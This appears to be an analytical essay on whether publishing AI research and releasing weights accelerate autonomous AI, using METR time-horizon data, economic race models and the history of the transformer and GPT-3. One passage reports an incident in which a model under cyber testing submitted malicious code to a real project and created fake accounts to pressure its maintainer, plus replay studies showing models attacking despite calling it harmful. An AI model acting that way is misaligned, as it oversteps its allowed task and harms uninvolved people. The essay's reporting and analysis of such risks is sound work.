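# Does publishing AI research speed up dangerous autonomous systems, and does a focus on augmenting people change that?

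## What do openness, autonomy and augmentation mean here?

Some organisations that develop artificial intelligence publish their methods for anyone to use, some keep nearly all their research secret, and most do something in between. Critics of open publication argue that it speeds up the development of powerful autonomous systems and lets more developers build them. Its defenders argue that it spreads understanding of the technology and keeps a few companies from controlling it.

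Suppose researchers at a lab find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. If they publish, other developers can use the method, outside scientists can look for mistakes in it, and students can learn from it. If they keep it secret, the lab has an advantage until someone else has the same idea or an employee takes it to a rival.

This choice came up in practice in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,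 the writer Ramez Naam (2026) called the redactions irresponsible, arguing that the public needs such evidence to judge where AI is heading. Naam wanted evidence about the pace of research, which differs from instructions for training models, but the two can be hard to separate. METR found some of the redactions difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

### What a lab can release

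In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2017) called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. A lab can publish a paper that describes a method and its results but leaves readers to rebuild the method themselves. It can release the code, which saves them that work, or the data used to train a model. It can release the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. It can also report what its models can do, explain how it makes them safe, or disclose its goals and plans. A lab may be open in some of these ways and not in others. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but worried that openness about code and science could make a race between developers closer.

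The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, sorted the same items into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Krakovna considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a description when the settings need long tuning and hardware differs. A lab could also publish the code that defines a system's goal and withhold the code that pursues it. Much of this depends on rebuilding being slow, which was a safer assumption in 2016. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do that reliably, publishing a good paper is nearly equivalent to publishing the code.

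CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines an open model as one whose weights anyone can download, run and adjust. With a closed model, the developer controls access, often by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting customers send requests over the internet. Someone who downloads weights benefits from a very expensive training run without paying for it, and the developer cannot take the weights back. But weights alone do not show how the developer made the model. Reproducing it from scratch takes nearly all of the components, including the data and the training process, which many open-weight releases leave out. A developer can therefore release either the model or the method without the other.

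### How a language model becomes an agent

Which of these releases matters most depends on the stage of development it helps.

A language model begins as a large network with random weights. In *pretraining*, a program feeds it an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next fragment, or token, from the ones before. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the average loss,

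L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens. A low loss means that the text rarely surprises the model. Getting there forces the network to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but the result is a system that continues text, with no particular tendency to finish a job.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good responses, and afterwards with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. This works best where a computer can grade the attempts, for instance by running tests on code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method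 is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a research direction.

Finally, a developer or customer can run the model as an *agent*. A program called the scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. On long jobs, the scaffold also has the model summarise its earlier work so that the input stays short enough to process.

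Algorithmic progress, such as a published improvement to pretraining, lets every developer who adopts it reach the same performance with less computation. Halving the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the hardware, so researchers use the term *effective compute* for the computation used multiplied by the gain from better methods. A published recipe for reinforcement learning more directly affects whether a model can complete a long task. A better scaffold requires no training, so anyone with access to a model can try it the same day. Released weights let a newcomer skip pretraining and start with reinforcement learning. Even if a developer keeps its methods and weights secret, others can train their own models on its model's outputs, which is called distillation.

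### Autonomy and the time horizon

Autonomous capability is the ability of an AI system to carry out long, many-step tasks without a person directing the steps. The best-known attempt to put a number on it is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the (geometric) average time of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success. In a simple form the curve is

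p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human working time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the agent succeeds half the time. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon: if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task must depend on one another, as in debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

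Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 at about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is that wide because the test contains few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were using longer and more open-ended tasks. The 12-hour figure is therefore out of date, and probably too low, for the most capable systems.

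The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

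A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can complete long technical tasks with a clear endpoint, but weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement. Naam compared horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about the use of AI inside their own companies. An extrapolation from general benchmark scores put the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. The ratio shouldn't carry much weight, because the 26.7 hours is a projection that METR never measured. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of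 the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

### What makes an autonomous system dangerous

A person can direct a capable agent to do harm, or the agent can take harmful steps that nobody asked for. An incident in July 2026 illustrates the second possibility. AISI was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

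AISI tested the model with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off to find out what it could do. The incident is therefore limited evidence about the product ordinary customers use. It is more informative about open-weight models, since anyone who runs one can connect it to the internet and remove its safety features.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the episode in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently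 attacked in situations where their own answers described the attack as harmful. Autonomy matters here because a person approving each step would have had many chances to stop the attack.

### Augmentation and substitution

Augmentation means designing AI so that a person using it does better work while still taking part in the task. Labour substitution means designing or using AI to do the job instead of the person. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that publishes much of its research, presents its work as augmentation.

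METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of active working time to speed up a script used in training models, and randomly assigned each of them an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study measured people and AI working together, whereas the time horizon measures AI alone. But it was a small pilot that compared two AI systems, so it does not show how either compares with no AI.

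Now suppose the engineer's employer puts Fable 5 in a scaffold, gives it the same script and leaves it running overnight. Nobody has to watch, because the result can be scored by timing it. The employer has moved from augmentation to substitution by changing the setup around the model, without changing its weights. The boundary between the two is also blurry. An engineer who approves every change without reading it is taking part in name only, and a firm whose engineers each get more done may decide to employ fewer of them. A lab's stated aim of helping people is therefore a weaker guide than it seems to whether its work will augment or replace them, at least once other people can run its models or copy its methods.

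### The frontier and the followers

Publishing research could speed up AI in two ways. It could advance the frontier, so that the most capable system of a given year is more capable than it would have been, and it could also increase the number of developers close behind. Bostrom made a similar distinction between spreading existing techniques and speeding up the discovery of new ones.

Suppose the leading lab publishes a method that halves computation. A lab six months behind catches up a little, but the frontier does not move immediately. It moves later if the follower combines the method with its own idea and overtakes the leader, or if the leader builds on what outsiders do with the published work. In either case, the relevant measure is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier something happens because of the publication. If the follower would have found the method itself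 in three months, publication saved it at most three months.

The distinction matters because the danger that nobody knows how to control the most capable system depends on how fast the frontier advances, while the danger of a careless or malicious developer depends on how many developers there are. For illustration, suppose each developer at some level of capability has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 6% with three developers (1 − 0.98³) and about 26% with fifteen. This calculation leaves out what defenders of openness care about most, which is that more developers may also mean more people finding faults and less power in any one company's hands.

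AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The followers have been catching up in this area, though the comparison leaves out whatever the leading labs have built and not released. It also doesn't show the cause, which could be published research, distillation, more hardware or the followers' own discoveries.

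## How could publishing research speed up AI, and how could it slow it down?

Any number of labs can use the same training method at once, which isn't true of a chip. Economists call goods that can be shared this way *non-rival*, and Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness starts from this property. If a lab publishes a method, other labs can adopt it at little extra cost, without spending months rediscovering it. Over a few years, they can also build on it.

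Bostrom expected the immediate effect of more openness to be small, because most AI research was already public in 2017. That reason applies less to a lab that keeps nearly all its research secret.

### Who pays for the research

Publication could also slow research down by making it less profitable. A company that spends heavily on finding a better method hopes to earn the money back while its rivals lack the method. Bostrom drew on an argument, associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that monopoly profits raise prices but fund later inventions. If a law or a strong professional norm pushed every AI developer to publish, each lab would know in advance that its rivals would get its discoveries, and might spend less on making them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) includes a similar cost. A developer that makes its model more open loses some revenue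 because it can no longer charge directly for use, but it gains indirect benefits such as a better reputation.

Under a rule requiring openness, firms would still have some reasons to invest in research. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing. A firm that does its own research is better at understanding what others publish, and publishing helps it recruit. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company whose new extraction technique pays off in its own mines even if competitors copy it. An AI company with a large stock of chips could benefit in the same way. The rule would also reduce duplicated work and patent negotiations to some extent. Bostrom concluded that it could speed up or slow down research overall.

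One lab's voluntary decision to publish is more likely to speed up AI. Its rivals can still keep their own discoveries secret and profit from them, so they have nearly as much reason to invest as before, and they get the lab's discoveries as well. For simplicity, Bostrom assumed that the lab would otherwise have spent the profit it gave up by publishing on something with no effect on technology. That is doubtful for companies that reinvest much of their money in research. If such a company loses customers or investors by publishing, its own research shrinks, and that loss counts against what everyone else gains.

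Giving inventions away can slow economic growth. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models an economy in which volunteers invent products and give away the designs, while companies invent other products and sell them at a mark-up. At first the free products add to the total, so growth rises. But consumers spend part of their budgets on them, so commercial profits fall and companies do less research. In the long run, the economy can lose more commercial inventions than it gains free ones. In the model this always happens when the commercial mark-up is below about 70%. Saint-Paul's numerical example has a mark-up of about 43% and long-run growth of 1% a year without volunteers. By the model's formula, adding volunteers equal to 1% of the workforce would lower that growth to about 0.6%.

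This result applies better to free models than to published methods. A free open-weight model competes for the same customers as a paid one, as the free products do in Saint-Paul's economy. A published training method mostly lowers other developers' costs. Saint-Paul's model also assumes that a company's proprietary inventions make later inventions cheaper by as much as free ones do, so it leaves out the main benefit people claim for openness. Bostrom knew of the model and still guessed that a philanthropic funder would speed progress more by publishing, at least if the research was theoretical or improved general processes and did not produce a direct competitor to a commercial product.

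### How much sooner? A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the effect on a rival might be. Suppose the rival's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and the leading lab publishes an idea that multiplies effective compute by m. The idea moves the rival ahead on its own growth path by s years, where g^s = m, so

s = ln(m) / ln(g).

If g is 10 and m is 3, s is about 0.48 years, or 5.7 months.

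The gain lasts only until the rival would have found the idea anyway. Suppose that would have taken 12 months. The table shows four milestones, each a fixed level of effective compute.

| Month the rival reaches the milestone, with publication | Month without publication | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

Without publication, the rival finds the idea in month 12, and the resulting jump in effective compute takes it to the third milestone that month. From then on, its progress is the same with or without publication. If effective compute grew faster, the same idea would save less calendar time. At 100-fold growth a year it would save 2.9 months, although each month would cover more progress.

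If the rival builds on the idea instead of only using it, and each improvement leads to the next, getting the first idea 12 months early means getting every later one 12 months early too. The gain then lasts beyond the date when the secret would have got out anyway. But the rival's chips do not arrive any sooner. If better methods and more hardware contribute equally to tenfold annual growth in effective compute (about 3.2-fold a year each), getting all the methods 12 months early moves effective compute forward by six months. That gain would be permanent, provided that nobody could have found a shortcut to the later ideas.

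Publication might also raise the growth rate by bringing in more researchers with different approaches. If the rate rose from tenfold to twelvefold a year, the rival would move almost one month further ahead of its old path each year the higher rate lasted. After six years, this gain would be about as large as the gain from the original idea.

The publishing lab can gain from this too. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, studied industries in which each invention builds on the last and different firms try different approaches. Imitation cuts an inventor's profit from the current product, but it raises the chance that someone will find the next improvement, from which the inventor can also profit. For example, suppose a lab working alone has a 50% chance each year of finding the next improvement, so it waits two years on average. If a second lab with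 an independent approach has the same chance, there is a 75% chance each year that at least one of them succeeds, and the average wait falls to 16 months.

Bessen and Maskin pointed to software, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on the spreadsheet VisiCalc, and Excel built on Lotus. After American courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the firms that acquired most of the new patents reduced their research spending relative to sales. This evidence is only suggestive, since those firms may have differed from others in many ways.

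Their argument holds only if imitation is slow or costly enough that the inventor still earns something, and if the inventor can learn from imitators' improvements. A competitor could buy a copy of Lotus and see what was new in it, but it is harder to work out a training method from a finished AI model. A rival that reads published papers but publishes nothing therefore gives little back. Publication is more likely to advance the frontier, as well as help followers, when the labs that use the published work also publish.

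### Why a few months can matter in a race

Bostrom's long-run concern was what he called the control problem, which is how to design very advanced AI to do what its designers intend. If openness brings such AI sooner, there is less time to solve this problem. He also thought safety research would be fairly open anyway, so more openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. But he expected more openness to speed up AI only modestly, and gave more weight to its effect on competition between developers.

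The 5.7-month gain in the worked example makes little difference to someone who expects advanced AI in several decades, but it is nearly the whole lead of a top lab that is six months ahead of its nearest rival.

A lab with a large lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. Bostrom imagined a case where part of an AI's control system would take six months to design and test, and the work could start only once the rest of the AI was working. A lab with a year's lead could stop to do this work, but a lab with a few weeks' lead would probably lose its place to a less careful competitor. A lead also makes it easier to use safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer far ahead could use it and keep its lead.

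Openness also increases the number of competitors, and a larger group is more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a careful Dr. Good, who works out the principles of AI and publishes them but holds off building a superintelligence until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and builds it, so the most careless person sets the pace for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably nowhere near the frontier, though, and a careless developer would need a great many chips as well as the published research.

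In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled how extra competitors affect the pace of AI development. Labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its compute to capability research and the race takes about 28 months. With three, each devotes 50% and the race takes 18 months.

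These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts, since Gan chose the model's settings so that three labs would spend 50% and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The effect can also reverse. If every new lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, each lab's research share can fall as more join, although the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

Bostrom saw an important exception to the racing argument when advanced AI is far away. An idea published today would then spread to everyone before the final stage anyway, so publishing it would not reduce the eventual leader's lead. A lab could therefore be open early and become secretive later. But if a lab can reverse its openness, that openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. The exception is also weaker than it was in 2017, because it is harder to assume that the final stage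 is far off now that leading developers are using AI to speed up their own research.

### Could complete openness end the race?

Gan's model also suggests that openness could slow AI down. If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead of the others, so working faster no longer improves a lab's chance of winning. Each lab's research also advances everyone's systems, so each lab has to count all the extra danger its research creates rather than only a share of it. In Gan's scenario, the three labs cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 0.06%, and the race takes 69 months instead of 18.

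This mechanism is much the same as the lost profit that worried Schumpeter's followers. Complete openness removes the reward for getting there early, so research slows. An economist who wants more innovation would see that slowdown as a drawback, but it is the main appeal of openness to someone who fears a race.

So a little openness could speed AI up, while complete openness could slow it down. An ordinary published paper narrows the leader's lead but does not remove the prize for winning. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal: labs publish after a delay, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals who have agreed to nothing can also read the results. Krakovna noted in 2016 that outsiders can hardly verify how much of its technical work a company shares. A lab that publishes alone, while its competitors keep their secrets, is about as far from Gan's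 ideal as possible. I therefore don't expect the voluntary publication that labs practise to produce the slowdown Gan describes.

Disclosing capabilities without methods may do more to slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that hold back together to limit a shared danger. The longer a firm can hide what its internal systems can do, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to stop holding back. Earlier disclosure would reduce that temptation. However, Bostrom cites a simple model, built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which more transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The models probably disagree because labs that are already holding back together can use the information to catch a breach early, while labs that are not cooperating mostly learn how hard they have to race.

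### Power and outside scrutiny

One advantage of close competition is that a single developer is less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such a monopoly less likely overall, but thought openness could favour either large or small groups, depending on what is scarce.

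If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most compute leads, and that is likely to be a government or a rich company. Openness helps small groups when compute is plentiful and only an idea is missing. Bostrom illustrated this with a toy model in which building advanced AI takes five ideas and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in the time available. A team of ten then has a 65% chance of finding each (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The team is about 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to finish if both must find all five ideas themselves (6.5⁵), but only 6.5 times as likely if four are public. The enormous cost of training a frontier model suggests that compute is scarce at present, so a lone inventor is less likely to win than a government or a rich company.

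If developers build advanced AI systems from the same published code, all of the systems may share the same flaw. They might then be unable to keep one another in check, so having many of them would not necessarily make the world safer.

Openness lets outsiders look for such flaws, but it also lets them improve the AI's capabilities, so defenders of openness need a reason to think that safety gains more. Bostrom's first reason was that developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because performance tests give quick, clear results. His second was that everyone benefits from safety, so outsiders may care about it more than a company's staff, who have stronger reasons to improve the product.

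In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had chaired a research laboratory, argued more broadly that secrecy weakens those who practise it. The essay is about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which can be corrected without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect. Critics can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal when science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the more influential side wins. People can also use secrecy to hide waste and protect careers, and others who see them get away with it learn to do the same. Kantrowitz thought secrecy had worked in the Second World War because the scientific organisations were new and these habits had not had time to spread.

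The essay's best evidence comes from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open academic research on codes, partly because it might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own. Kantrowitz concluded that the NSA expected large secret programmes abroad to miss things that a few mathematicians working openly would find, and asked why the NSA would not miss such things too.

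One example cannot establish the general claim, and the NSA's record is mixed. The agency probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking technique, years before academics published it. Many companies also develop good products in secret, because they lose customers if the products are bad. For an AI company, this pressure corrects only some errors. Customers soon notice if a model writes broken code, but they can't tell whether its safety tests would miss a rare and serious failure. Kantrowitz's argument is therefore strongest for safety research.

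Kantrowitz wrote that "openness accelerates progress". Applied to AI capabilities, this argument is awkward for anyone who defends openness as safe, because someone who wants more time to prepare for advanced AI could take it as a reason for secrecy.

### What evidence would tell these views apart

How much publishing a result changes the pace of AI depends largely on how long other labs would take to find it on their own, which Ben Cottier has tried to estimate for language models. If they would usually need only a few weeks, publication barely changes the pace, and secrecy does little to protect a lead. Cases in which several labs report the same method at about the same time would be evidence of such quick rediscovery. Published reports probably make rediscovery look slower than it is, because they leave out labs that find a method and keep it secret.

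A rival can also get an idea by hiring someone who knows it, through a leak or by distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for the release of model weights, and the same reasoning applies to methods. If each route delivers at a constant average rate and the routes are independent, the rates add. Three routes that would each take 12 months on average would together deliver the idea in an average of four months. In the earlier example, publication could bring a milestone forward by the full amount only if the rival would otherwise have gone without the idea for at least 5.7 months. With these three routes, the chance of that is only about 24%.

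Commey argues mainly that withholding research delays only those who have no other way to get it. A well-funded competitor can hire a lab's engineers, but a university group that studies safety usually can't. Secrecy might therefore slow outside scrutiny more than it slows the race. Evidence that rivals depend heavily on published work would count against this. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country, a follower that relies little on diffusion closes the gap faster, and withholding research would do little to stop it. Commey notes that the time sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute has not been measured.

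It would also help to know whether compute or ideas limit developers more. Comparing labs that have access to the same published methods but very different amounts of compute could show this. If their models still differ greatly, compute is the main constraint, and publication tightens the race less than Bostrom feared. If a lab with modest compute catches up soon after a method is published, ideas were the constraint. Some methods show their value only in very large training runs. A small lab could hardly discover one of these by itself or do much with it once it was published, so publication would mainly help rivals that are already large.

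Studies of past publications will face selection bias, because labs choose what to release. According to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a model of when firms give away their AI, a firm has more reason to stay closed the further its AI is ahead of the open alternatives. If the same is true of methods, the published ones are disproportionately those that rivals already had or were about to find. The measured effect of publishing them would then be smaller than the effect of a leading lab publishing its best unpublished work.

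## How much did published research speed up language models in the past?

The history of language models from 2012 to 2023 is useful evidence because most leading labs published their methods in those years. The same labs now keep much more secret, so this evidence applies only to the past. Progress in that period fairly clearly depended on published ideas, but it is much harder to tell how much later it would have come without publication.

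### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made training a language model about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which methods were responsible.

In their first experiments, called ablations, they replaced one component of a small modern model with an older version and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components they tested, such as the optimizer and the way the model represents word order, made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together gave a gain of 7.9 times over a typical network from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better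 data and other methods they did not test, the total gain at this small scale was about 76 times, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

They attribute most of the gap to methods that help more as the training run gets larger, especially the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule.

Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Before that, a common design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which must finish processing one token before it starts the next. It keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed size, and information from an early sentence can be lost over many updates.

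A transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones, using a calculation called attention. For each token i, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. It then takes a weighted average of the values of all tokens up to that point:

output(i) = Σ w(i,j) v(j), with w(i,j) proportional to exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d),

where d is the length of the query and the weights add up to one. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, however far back it is. During training, a computer can do this for every token in a passage at the same time, which suits chips that run many calculations in parallel.

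Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with training computation C:

L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α).

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4 (10^(0.093/0.067 − 1)). Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at weaker performance to 29-fold at stronger performance. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

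The Chinchilla rule is a way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a correction, now named after their model Chinchilla. They found that the model and the text should grow about equally, so with ten times the computation, each would be 3.2 times larger.

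Their formula for the loss shows why this matters:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, its limited size added about 0.06 to its loss and its limited training text added about 0.25, so it was much too large for the amount of text. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would have the same predicted loss with a third of the computation.

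Gundlach and colleagues credit the Chinchilla rule with a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget, and the other methods they counted with a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying these by the transformer's 352-fold gain gives a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they measured each method's share in logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360)). Both came from companies that openly published them.

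The reconstruction leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data and many small improvements could explain it, or the 22,000 estimate could be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting a bias in that estimate might lower it about tenfold, which would eliminate the gap.

The extrapolation is the larger source of uncertainty. All the models Gundlach and colleagues trained had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times beyond the range they tested. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curve fixed at a measured point, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of it. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule,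 which is unclear for many models.

The study covers only pretraining up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning and agent scaffolds, so its main finding applies to the models that agents are built on.

The finding also gives some reason to doubt that publication helps small developers catch up. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they would expect from ten years of better hardware. Developers with large budgets gained much more from the transformer paper, even though anyone could read it.

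### GPT-3 and the models that followed

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, comes closer to measuring time. Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models, mostly during 2022, and consulted about 17 people who had worked on large language models. OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and customers could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

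Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Nobody replicated GPT-3 and shared the result until 23 months after publication, when Meta released OPT-175B. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average, and researchers could apply to download its weights.

The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was compute. Cottier estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to $49 million. For a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 on donated hardware but could not get enough chips. The final run for Meta's later copy cost about $1.7 million, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

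Expertise was the second obstacle. Training runs at this scale often fail, so a team needed people who had trained very large models before and could find the fault. Money could partly make up for a lack of skill. Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute, but that about four experienced people could have done it with $10 million.

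A lack of algorithmic ideas did not hold anyone back much, but Cottier attributes this to most of the ideas already being public. It is therefore only weak evidence that publishing methods makes little difference. If labs had kept the transformer and the details of GPT-3's training secret, a shortage of ideas might have been a serious obstacle.

Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the followers most. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a similar model, but according to Cottier, they had not realised how useful one would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. They built several such models after GPT-3.

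Much of this publicity came from people using the model. OpenAI had deliberately made the paper dull, and public interest stayed low for about seven weeks. It rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples online, including working code that GPT-3 had written. A lab could therefore keep its method secret and still speed up its rivals by showing them what its model can do.

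### How much time the papers saved

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and Kaplan's scaling rule, others would have taken six months (90% interval: one to 18 months) to either develop a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling rule behind it.

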